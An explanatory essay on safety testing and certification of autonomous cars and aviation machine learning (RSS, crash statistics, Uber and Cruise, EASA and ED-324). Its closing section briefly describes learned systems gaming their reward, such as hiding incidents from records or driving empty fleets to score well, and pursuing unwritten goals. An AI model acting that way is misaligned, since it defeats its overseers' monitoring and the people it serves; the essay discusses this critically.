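No company can drive far enough before launch to measure how often its cars kill people, so researchers try to choose better tests. In scenario-based testing, which the German PEGASUS project developed for motorways, engineers describe a type of situation by a few numbers and vary them. For a car cutting in, these might be the gap, the two speeds, the duration of the lane change, the grip of the road and the angle of the sun. Ten values for each of the six numbers give a million combinations. If each lasts 20 seconds, one computer running in real time would need 231 days to simulate them all, and each additional number multiplies that time by ten.

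Most of these runs are uneventful. Rare-event simulation concentrates on the others. Suppose that on one trip in a million the sun is low and a pedestrian steps out at the worst moment, and that the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of these cases. A simulator that samples ordinary trips needs about a billion of them to produce 100 crashes, which is enough to estimate the crash rate to within roughly 10%. If the engineers simulate only trips with both low sun and a pedestrian, they get 100 crashes from about 1,000 runs. They then correct for the rarity of the situation:

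0.1 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁷ crashes per trip

Importance sampling, a more general version, makes many dangerous conditions more common at once. It weights each simulated crash by the probability of its conditions in real traffic divided by their probability in the simulator. Both methods require knowing how often the conditions occur in real traffic. If low sun and a badly timed pedestrian coincide on ten trips in a million rather than one, the estimate above is ten times too low.

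The simulator may also be wrong. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that validating a simulator against one version of the driving software does not validate it for the next. The new version might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and a simulator built without data on their reactions to that behaviour will not reproduce the confusion. All three worked for Mobileye, which was promoting an alternative. They also warn that developers can tune a car to pass a fixed list of scenarios, as students can memorise old exam papers.

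### Falsification and the Toyota engine

Engineers can also use an optimiser to search for dangerous cases. Researchers call this falsification, and Toyota's 2014 engine models became one of its standard problems. A petrol engine needs about 14.7 parts of air to one part of fuel by mass for its catalytic converter to work well. Whenever the driver moves the accelerator, the airflow changes and the controller has to adjust the fuel. Toyota's engineers published three versions of the problem, ranging from a realistic model to one simple enough for mathematical proofs.

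They wrote the requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Suppose a requirement is that whenever the pedal moves, the mixture must stay within 2% of its target from one second until five seconds afterwards. An ordinary test only reports whether the controller passed. A falsification tool calculates by how much:

margin = 2% − largest error between one and five seconds

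If one pattern of pedal movements gives a largest error of 1.2%, the margin below the 2% limit is 0.8%. If a slightly faster pattern gives an error of 1.7%, the margin falls to 0.3%, so the optimiser tries an even faster one. When an error reaches 2.1%, the margin is negative and the tool has found a counterexample. The method needs only a simulation that it can run many times, so it works for engine models too complicated for the verification tools that prove properties of small networks. But if the search finds no counterexample, the controller may still be faulty.

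The same technique works for driving. The optimiser can vary the sun's angle and when a pedestrian steps out, and the margin is the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. It soon finds crashes that no driver could avoid, such as when the pedestrian runs into the side of the car. Engineers then need a rule to decide which crashes the car should have prevented.

### A formula for a safe distance

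Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues proposed a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They tried to guarantee that a car will never cause a crash, since nobody can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car surrounded by others on a motorway, for example, cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS puts the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical form, starting from common-sense rules such as not hitting the car in front, not cutting in recklessly and driving carefully where visibility is poor.

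For two cars travelling in the same direction, the rear car must keep at least this distance:

d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b_r. The front car brakes at a rate of at most b_f. If the formula gives a negative result, the required distance is zero.

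Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² and then brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The rear car covers 12.5 metres in the response time at its original speed and another 0.25 metres through acceleration. It is then moving at 26 m/s and needs 84.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 39.1 metres, so

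d = 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 39.1 ≈ 58 metres

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car has to begin braking within half a second, at 4 m/s² or more, and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula allows for the worst case, so the cars do not touch. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too short, so it covers the whole journey. With several cars nearby, the software calculates the limit for each one and obeys the strictest. It can apply these limits to the commands of any planner, including a neural network, so RSS can also serve as the monitor in a runtime assurance system.

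The safe distance depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance drops from 58 metres to 16. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² when the formula assumed 8, the rear car can obey every rule and still hit it at 28 km/h. Cautious values also have a drawback, because a gap of 58 metres is 2.3 seconds at this speed, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into it. Mobileye's "On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" accepts this trade-off and proposes that regulators choose the values, with different ones for wet or icy roads. This is reasonable, because how much caution people can expect from others on the road is a public matter, but it leaves regulators with the hardest question, which is what the values should be.

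The formula also assumes that the car has correctly located everything around it. With low sun in its camera, a car might calculate a safe distance to the wrong object. Mobileye addresses this by using separate sensing systems. If each of two systems makes a dangerous mistake about once in 32,000 hours, and the mistakes are independent, both will go wrong in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Mobileye therefore claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to validate the sensing. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because heavy rain, for example, can degrade a camera and a lidar together. The same assumption was the weak point when NASA's researchers considered letting several programs vote.

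Logicians have studied Mobileye's rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the company wrote them as equations of motion without formalising their logic, so nobody could work out what they imply. It expresses them in a logic of obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof that cars following the rules do not collide. The proof covers movement along the road but not lane changes. The researchers also used tools to turn the proved model into a program, which they ran in simulation to see where the model and the simulated cars disagreed. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) presents the main benefit as breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check, and treats a full proof of safety as a goal researchers have yet to reach.

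RSS came from Mobileye, which wanted regulators to adopt a common rule early because agreement on what counts as careful driving would make its products easier to sell and defend in court. RSS is one of the clearer cases of demand for approval leading to research. Its ideas also reached the standards, and ISO 21448 lists the Mobileye paper in its bibliography.

### What the crash records show

For driverless cars already in service, researchers can compare crash rates directly. Almost all of this evidence concerns Waymo.

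| Comparison | Miles | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues (2024) | 7.1 million | Human crash rates, corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting | 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries, 55% fewer police-reported crashes |
| Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) | 25.3 million | Insurance claims against human drivers | 92% fewer injury claims, 88% fewer property claims |
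| Kusano and colleagues (2025) | 56.7 million | Human crash rates for 11 types of crash | Largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections |

The insurance figures come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which is about how to price insurance for autonomous cars. They are useful because claimants and insurers, not Waymo, decide what becomes a claim. Newer equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage, which hardly shrank when the researchers compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars that have modern driver assistance. Injury claims were still 90% lower and property damage claims 86% lower.

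Waymo's own staff worked on all three comparisons. The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published the one covering 56.7 million miles, which is about a fifth of the distance Waymo had reported by September 2026. Peer-reviewed results therefore lag well behind the fleet's mileage, and Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and operating cities in the meantime.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) includes every company that files driverless crash reports with NHTSA. It compares the mix of crash types with the mix for human drivers. This requires no mileage figures, but it cannot show whether a company crashes more or less often overall. Intersection and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, which fits Waymo's results. The paper also cites a study that matched automated and human crashes by circumstances and found automated ones less likely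 in most scenarios. The best-known exceptions were turns and driving at dawn or dusk. Low sun is one of several possible reasons.

Together, these comparisons make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the same streets, but they are not evidence about other companies' cars. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in Texas involving cars from Avride, a smaller operator, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). The agency questioned whether the software could competently change lanes and respond to vehicles ahead.

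### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* reports that the backup driver was watching television on her phone.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the car's speed of about 19 metres per second, she was more than 100 metres away, roughly four times the distance needed for an emergency stop. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings. Its label for her switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and predicted her path from scratch. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency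 braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed that software to wait one second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms.

In SOTIF's terms, the Uber crash combined an incomplete specification with foreseeable misuse. A fairly basic analysis would have included people crossing in the wrong place and backup drivers getting bored. Uber had the sensors it needed but no team responsible for this kind of analysis. The NTSB found that its self-driving unit had no safety division or formal safety plan, and that it supervised its backup drivers poorly.

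In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and steered the car to the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car responded to trouble by pulling over, the equivalent of the backup manoeuvre in runtime assurance. This is usually sensible, but the designers had not allowed for a case in which the car must not move at all. Choosing correctly required detecting that someone was under the car, which no simple monitor could do.

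Cruise then made things much worse by leaving the dragging out of its early accounts to regulators or failing to draw attention to it. California suspended its driverless permits within weeks, the company later admitted to filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis at the end of 2024. Engineers could have corrected the technical failure, but the business ended because the authorities no longer trusted what the company told them. Regulators can't rely much on safety evidence when they suspect that the company has left out the bad parts.

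### Systems trained end to end

Both cars had separate programs for recognising objects and for deciding what to do. Some newer systems, such as those from Tesla and the British company Wayve, use one large network trained to turn camera images into a path for the car. This tends to produce smoother driving and saves engineers from writing thousands of rules, but it makes several of these safety methods harder to use.

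ISO 21448 organises its tests around sensing, planning and actuation, but an end-to-end network combines sensing and planning. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian in glare, engineers may not be able to tell whether the network missed the pedestrian or detected them and drove on anyway. Engineers can train the network to output a list of detected objects as well, but the list might be correct even if the network doesn't use it to choose the car's path. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) needs distances and speeds, so a company that wants to use it as a monitor may have to build the separate recognition system it had hoped to avoid.

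The effects of correcting a mistake are also less predictable. If engineers retrain the network on more pictures of low sun, its behaviour at roundabouts may change slightly, so they have to repeat all their tests. The simulator also has to generate realistic camera images, whereas simulating inputs for a conventional planner requires only a list of objects and positions.

End-to-end training weakens falsification and crash statistics less, because they depend only on what the car does. It therefore shifts the safety argument towards testing the whole car, where evidence takes longest to collect. ISO has added a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, on errors in the AI models themselves. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) outlines its planned scope.

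### The rules in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations are credible, monitor its cars in service and fit them with a data recorder. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) notes that the forum adopted two regulations, and the dates probably differ because the two follow different procedures.

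The core of the rules is a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that the manufacturer must argue that its system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain, the declared conditions in which it is meant to work. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. The draft set no numerical targets. It required that the car's driving not cause a collision, which is close to the aim of RSS, but it gave no formula. How well the rules work will depend largely on how well each authority can judge an argument written by a company with far more engineers.

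The European Union also applies type approval to automated vehicles, and Sidley describes its regulation on them as extensive. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes a named company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

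The United States voted for the UN rules, but they bind American manufacturers only if NHTSA writes them into its own standards. So far the agency has mostly removed obstacles. During 2026 it proposed to exempt cars without manual controls from rules on wipers, defrosters and brake pedals. Carter (2026) reports in *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* that in October it proposed equipment for such cars, including cyan lights. Covington notes that the braking proposal keeps the existing stopping distances but does not cover whether a car brakes when it should. NHTSA treats that as a separate question about the driving software, which is the question SOTIF addresses.

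The US has no uniform way to assess the safety of automated cars on its roads, according to an entry in the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules. NHTSA wants to define the skills such a car needs and to test them objectively and repeatably, and it had scheduled a request for public comment for October 2026. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a car passes. That certainty suits a system in which companies certify their own products, but it requires a fixed test, which is easy to train for. The UN's safety cases avoid that problem but rely on the authority's judgement.

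Congress has not settled the matter either. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute on the safety of autonomous vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 (CongressDocket). The bill deals with safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected at a hearing that companies would not routinely have to submit them to the government (Smart Cities Dive). This year's transportation bill, which is separate, contains rules for automated lorries. Petitioners were still urging House Democrats to abandon it in mid-November, according to Wilson's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026).

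### Less research, or less published research?

American companies have developed driverless cars for more than a decade without having to convince an authority that the cars drive safely, but American organisations still study safety. Waymo has published more crash comparisons than any other operator, and in 2020 an American organisation published UL 4600, a voluntary standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Companies also have commercial reasons to do this research. Waymo needs passengers, cities and insurers to trust it, and the collapse of Cruise showed investors how expensive a single crash can be.

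Uber is the best evidence that weak duties reduce safety work. Its car division had no formal safety plan when one of its cars killed Herzberg, and published a detailed framework for safety cases only the following year. Its air taxi division, which needed the FAA's approval to fly passengers, contributed to NASA's study of runtime assurance before it had a product. The comparison is imperfect, since NASA paid for that study and it began after the crash. Still, the comparison fits the argument in *The effect of AV company business models on safety* that companies without outside checks will put visible progress first.

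Other evidence suggests that companies keep some safety work secret. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew a proposed programme in which companies would have volunteered for federal oversight of their automated cars. Covington reports that the industry's comments had suggested hardly any would take part. A company may have done excellent safety work and still see no advantage in showing it to a regulator, or to lawyers who might use it after a crash. Favourable results are much more likely than unfavourable ones to appear in journals. Outsiders cannot measure how much unpublished work exists, so nobody can say with confidence how much less research companies do because of the weaker duties.

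Some safety work is useful only when companies share it. Rare-event simulation requires data on how often dangerous situations occur, and estimating sensor reliability requires records of when cameras and lidars fail together. Each operator collects this data for itself and has little reason to give it to competitors. In the United States, the most useful shared source is NHTSA's database of crash reports, which exists because the agency ordered companies to file them.

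## What the new standards ask of machine learning

Standards committees and regulators have spent about seven years working out what evidence a manufacturer should provide before putting a neural network in an aircraft. Their drafts are a good guide to the research that industry will fund, because companies seldom pay for much more evidence than they need to get a certificate.

### Why DO-178C fails for a neural network

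DO-178C requires engineers to trace code to requirements and, at the higher levels, to run tests that exercise all of it. A neural network can pass both checks and still give terrible advice.

The program that runs a network is only a few lines of arithmetic, which engineers can trace to a requirement that it calculate the network's output correctly. But the weights determine what the network does, and they come from training. Engineers can't trace any individual weight to a requirement or explain what it is for.

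Measuring test coverage does not help either. In the spoiler example, level A called for three tests because the code contained a decision with two conditions. A network's program repeats the same instructions for every neuron, so a single test case can give 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. One test would still give full coverage if all the weights were replaced with random numbers.

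EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee explained in SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* why the existing standards are unreliable for AI, and it has been writing a new standard to fill the gap. Aviation still has no certification process for AI-based systems, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

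### Learning assurance and the W

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process so that the trained model meets its requirements and works on inputs that were not in its training data. The evidence concerns the data and the model's behaviour more than the code.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V, with requirements leading down to code on one side and tests leading back up on the other. A joint report by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds traffic detectors for aircraft, added another V for learning, which makes a W. For a network that spots other aircraft in a camera picture, the work would go roughly like this:

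1. Engineers decide how early the system must warn the pilot, and work out what the network has to detect, at what distance and how reliably.
2. They declare the operational design domain, such as daylight with at least five kilometres' visibility.
3. They collect and label pictures that represent those conditions, and keep separate sets for training, tuning and testing.
4. They train the network and measure its performance on the test pictures.
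5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that it performs as well there as it did in the laboratory.
6. They install it and test the whole system against the original requirements.

Companies train networks on powerful machines and then convert them to run on small ones, often with less precise numbers, so the conversion needs its own check. DO-178C still applies to the program that runs the converted network.

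The operational design domain replaces much of what tracing used to provide. EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of the agency's latest guidance. Engineers who cannot show which rule produced an output can at least show that it arose in conditions for which they had gathered evidence.

Daedalean has a commercial interest in the process it helped design, because EASA will use that process to judge Daedalean's product. Few other organisations had built such a system, so EASA may not have had many partners to choose from.

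### What counts as evidence

One of EASA's objectives asks for a quantified limit on how much worse a network may perform in service than in testing. Researchers call this a generalisation bound. In the simplest version, testers draw n pictures at random from the conditions of use and find that the network gets a fraction ê of them wrong. With confidence 1 − δ, its true error rate e is then no more than

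e ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

If a model gets 1% of 10,000 pictures wrong, the margin at 95% confidence is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is at most about 2.2%. Halving that margin takes four times as many pictures.

The formula assumes that the pictures are an independent sample of what the camera will see in service. Consecutive frames from one flight are nearly identical, so 10,000 of them provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent pictures. Pictures taken in Swiss summers are also a poor guide to performance in Norwegian winters. EASA therefore has separate objectives for the data, which must be complete, correctly labelled and representative. Even with such data, a low average error rate can hide a serious weakness, such as a detector that makes all its errors on gliders and so can't be relied on to avoid them.

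The agency also wants evidence that no safety gaps exist anywhere in the operational design domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes, then checking that each has enough data and that the model is stable inside it. This becomes difficult quickly as the number of conditions grows. If engineers describe the domain by 12 conditions, such as sun angle, haze and distance, and divide each into five bands, they get 5¹² boxes, or about 244 million. A million pictures would leave at least 99.6% of the boxes empty. Engineers can discard impossible combinations and merge boxes where the difference does not matter, but they have to justify each choice. The method also covers only the conditions that somebody thought to list, and carmakers have the same difficulty with unknown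 hazards.

The network must also be robust, meaning that small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that no finite set of tests can establish this for every input. This limitation has created demand for tools that prove properties of networks. EASA and industry are exploring such proofs, along with runtime monitors, as possible ways to meet the objectives.

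EASA wrote some of these objectives before there was an agreed way to meet them, then managed research on how to do so. The two-year MLEAP project, which EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* describes, used funding from the European Union's Horizon Europe programme to look for concrete means of compliance with learning assurance. Airbus Protect, Numalis (a verification company) and a French metrology laboratory studied generalisation, the completeness of data and the robustness of models.

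EASA also asks for two kinds of explanation. Pilots need enough information, at the right moment, to decide whether to trust an output. Engineers and accident investigators need a more technical account of how the model reached it. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which show the parts of a picture that most influenced the result. A heatmap can reveal that a detector reacted to a cloud instead of an aircraft, but it does not explain how the model got from the picture to the result. Where engineers cannot fully understand a model, EASA expects additional safety measures, so a company can often make up for a poor explanation with a better safeguard.

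Engineers use some AI only on the ground, to help produce evidence. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) proposes that companies may not need to qualify a tool if they fully and independently verify its output. An AI agent that writes proofs would fit this principle well if a trusted program checked every proof.

### How far the documents reach

EASA grades AI by how much people hand over to it. This scale is separate from assurance levels A to E.

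- Level 0: AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.
- Level 1: AI helps a person to understand a situation or choose what to do.
- Level 2: AI decides and acts under a person's oversight.
- Level 3: AI operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

The joint committee's new standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is narrow in scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a draft for models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Companies may use it only up to assurance level C. The first edition leaves out security and human factors, and the committee has postponed reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, to the second edition.

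In August 2025 the committee drafting ED-324 was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, due on 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning was due in June 2027.

The committee describes the ceiling at level C as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology, and its members have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B. The amount of testing required is another reason to stop at level C. Regulators do not formally apply numerical failure targets to software, but if they did, the target for level C would be about one failure in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 airliners flying 3,000 hours a year could collect in one year, but the same fleet would need a century for level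 B. Manufacturers could collect such data without risk by running a network on board and ignoring its output. According to mefby, EASA's latest guidance allows for these "shadow operations".

EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, have a similar scope. The agency published them in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and include models that find patterns in unlabelled data, according to Unmanned Airspace. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it limits how critical an AI system may be at first and does not permit learning during operations. Engineers have to retrain a model on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change, because a system that changed its own weights in flight would no longer be the design that the authority had assessed. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that,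 in September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to public comments on the proposal.

EASA's concept papers set out what the agency expects to ask for, but they are not law. The proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) released in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules) and Level 3. The person responsible for a Level 3 system may be somewhere else or not present at all.

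When nobody is present, someone or something still has to notice trouble, and the mefby summary describes two ways to arrange this. A person can supervise remotely and intervene when the system raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can imitate a watchful human. This oversight system resembles the monitor in runtime assurance, although imitating a pilot's judgement is much harder than checking an altitude limit.

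Reinforcement learning poses a different difficulty because there are no labelled answers to measure a model against. Engineers write a reward, a formula that scores the results of the model's actions, and training finds behaviour that scores well. A company would therefore have to justify the formula as well as the data. Neither EASA's announcement nor its September conference paper explains what evidence about the reward the agency would accept. EASA was still presenting research on reinforcement learning in Cologne that month.

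Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* also lists large language models among the technologies that need guidance. According to mefby's summary, the proposed third issue could allow ready-made models, with strict limits on how critical their task is and careful evaluation of their performance. But a company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect all of its training data, so the evidence would have to come mostly from testing the model in its particular job, and a large part of learning assurance would be missing.

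The third issue might also allow credit for accidents that a system prevents. Aviation certification has traditionally considered what happens when a system fails and given no such credit. Under the proposal, a system that clearly makes flying safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, according to mefby, unless its failure could be catastrophic. This would give companies a reason to measure benefits as carefully as failures, but it would also tempt them to exaggerate the benefits.

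### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA has taken a different approach in its 2024 roadmap, which Bezzecchi and colleagues describe as a plan to learn from real projects, beginning with less critical ones, and write general rules later. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and starts with the fixed kind. It also warns against treating AI as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design it.

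The agency objects that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on how a company develops a model and too little on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's accuracy and expected error, the confidence in those figures, and the model's behaviour inside and outside its operational design domain. It also wants to know how much small changes in the input affect the output and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

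The FAA has a point that a good process is weak evidence of a good product. After decades of DO-178B and its successor, there is still no public evidence that software at the higher levels contains fewer defects. But at levels A and B, measurements of the finished model become inadequate for the same reason that testing does, so a regulator will have to rely on process or proof.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Techniques | Autonomy | Learning in service |
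|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324/ARP6983, first edition | Draft, due 31 December | Learning from labelled examples | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft, up to assurance level C | Excluded |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Consultation closed, responses pending | Learning from labelled or unlabelled data | Levels 1 and 2 | Not permitted |
| EASA's Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Consultation closed in August | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | Adds Level 3, including operation with nobody present | No change announced |
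| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | No fixed list | Low-criticality uses first | Fixed models first |

Europe and the United States may require different evidence about the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, warn that duplicated certification could make machine learning too expensive to use in aircraft. Manufacturers want one process, but research might be more varied while the two sets of requirements differ.

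### Cars

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It concentrates on machine learning without detailing particular methods, and engineers use it alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. For a pedestrian detector, they begin with what the car must do safely and derive requirements for the model and its data. They then build an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road.

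The approach in ISO/PAS 8800 is close to learning assurance, and the two industries borrow from each other. ED-324 draws on UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases. The main difference is that ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of aviation's ceiling at level C. Carmakers were already selling cars that used neural networks to decide when to brake, so a standard that excluded critical functions would have been of little use to them.

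PAS stands for "publicly available specification". ISO can publish one with less agreement than a full standard requires, but must turn it into a standard or withdraw it within six years.

### First approvals

In February 2020, EASA expected to certify the first AI in an aircraft by 2025 (Avionics International, 2020). The leading candidate was Daedalean's traffic detector, which the company wants to certify at level C in versions for aeroplanes and helicopters. AIN (2025) reported in June that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits and that approval was likely by the end of the year. AOPA, the American association of private pilots, also says the aeroplane version is going through certification with both agencies at once. Neither agency seems to have announced an approval. Another early candidate was a system that warns pilots when they are likely to run off the end of a runway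 (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*).

The FAA has agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network complies with its rules. The network recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. It belongs at level D because a failure would have only minor effects and the pilot makes the decision. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA recorded the agreed method in an approved issue paper, its usual way to settle a new question on a single project. The FAA did not relax its requirements for the network even though it is only one part of a larger program. Cofer, who led the account of Collins's runway experiment, also co-wrote the account of this project.

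An agreed method is a long way from a record of safe service. Still, it gives Collins and its competitors a precedent.

### How quickly the scope is widening

EASA has expanded the scope of its concept papers fairly quickly. The first issue, in 2021, covered only Level 1. The second added Level 2 in March 2024, and the proposed third added Level 3 and reinforcement learning just over two years later. Binding rules take longer, and EASA needed 20 months after the second issue to propose them for Levels 1 and 2. At that pace, it would propose rules for Level 3 and reinforcement learning in early 2028 and adopt them later.

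EASA can impose special conditions, which are requirements written for one project, and was already using its concept papers this way by 2023. Special conditions could allow reinforcement learning in an aircraft before any standard covers it, if an applicant were willing to pay for the safety argument.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, gives a much slower timetable in Halldale's article. He understands that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2, or at Level 3 with a human able to override, before 2035, and none without that override until about 2050. These dates are second-hand and seem inconsistent with EASA having already proposed rules for Level 2. But the first approval appears to have been delayed past 2025, and ED-324 has been delayed by six months.

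The exclusion of reinforcement learning is the most likely to end soon, because both EASA and the committee have begun work on the technique. But the standard will probably not cover it for several years, although the US Air Force has been flying AI agents in a modified fighter since 2022. The limits on learning in service and on levels A and B look likely to last longer. EASA intends to revisit its ceiling as assurance techniques improve, so any change will depend partly on research that no one has funded yet.

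## What certification does not ask: whether a system has its own goals

Even if committees lifted their limits on reinforcement learning and on levels A and B, a manufacturer would not have to show what outcome a learned component chooses its actions to achieve. Certification has never needed that evidence, because engineers could make five assumptions about the parts they assess. They could assume that people can write down what a part should do and list the ways it could cause harm. They could also assume that the part behaves in service as it did under test, that its failures are not aimed at gaps in the safeguards, and that it cannot change its monitor or its own assessment.

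Certification does not ask whether a system has its own goals, which is reasonable for a braking system but less so for a driving system trained to minimise recorded incidents. The driving system may have learned only to keep incidents from being recorded, not to prevent them.

### Writing down the intended function

A braking system's job can be described in a few sentences. When the driver presses the pedal with a certain force, the car must slow at a certain rate within a fraction of a second, and it must not brake by itself.

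People still get such requirements wrong, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's large engines sat further forward than on older 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS, software that moved the horizontal tail to bring the nose back down. Under its requirements, MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and acted again if the reading stayed high after the pilot had corrected the trim. On both fatal flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, as specified.

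Boeing had rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. Even a perfect proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash. But once investigators understood the mistake, Boeing could write better requirements. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

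Engineers who use reinforcement learning write down a score instead of a behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, give an example from their own industry:

R = c_s·R_s + c_u·R_u + c_c·R_c

The safety term R_s is −1 if the car has an accident and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term R_u penalises driving below the speed limit, and the comfort term R_c penalises jerky movement. The three constants set the balance between these terms. A fleet could score almost perfectly by stopping, waiting for the passengers to get out, locking the doors and driving empty along the motorway at exactly the speed limit. The engineers forgot to account for people wanting to use the cars. They can add a term for that, but the paper argues that a powerful enough optimiser will find another solution they did not anticipate.

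Even if the score is correct, training might produce a system that pursues something else, which happened to go together with a high score in training. That goal is not written down anywhere, so reviewers could not read it the way anyone at Boeing or the FAA could have read the requirement that MCAS rely on one sensor.

### Listing the hazards

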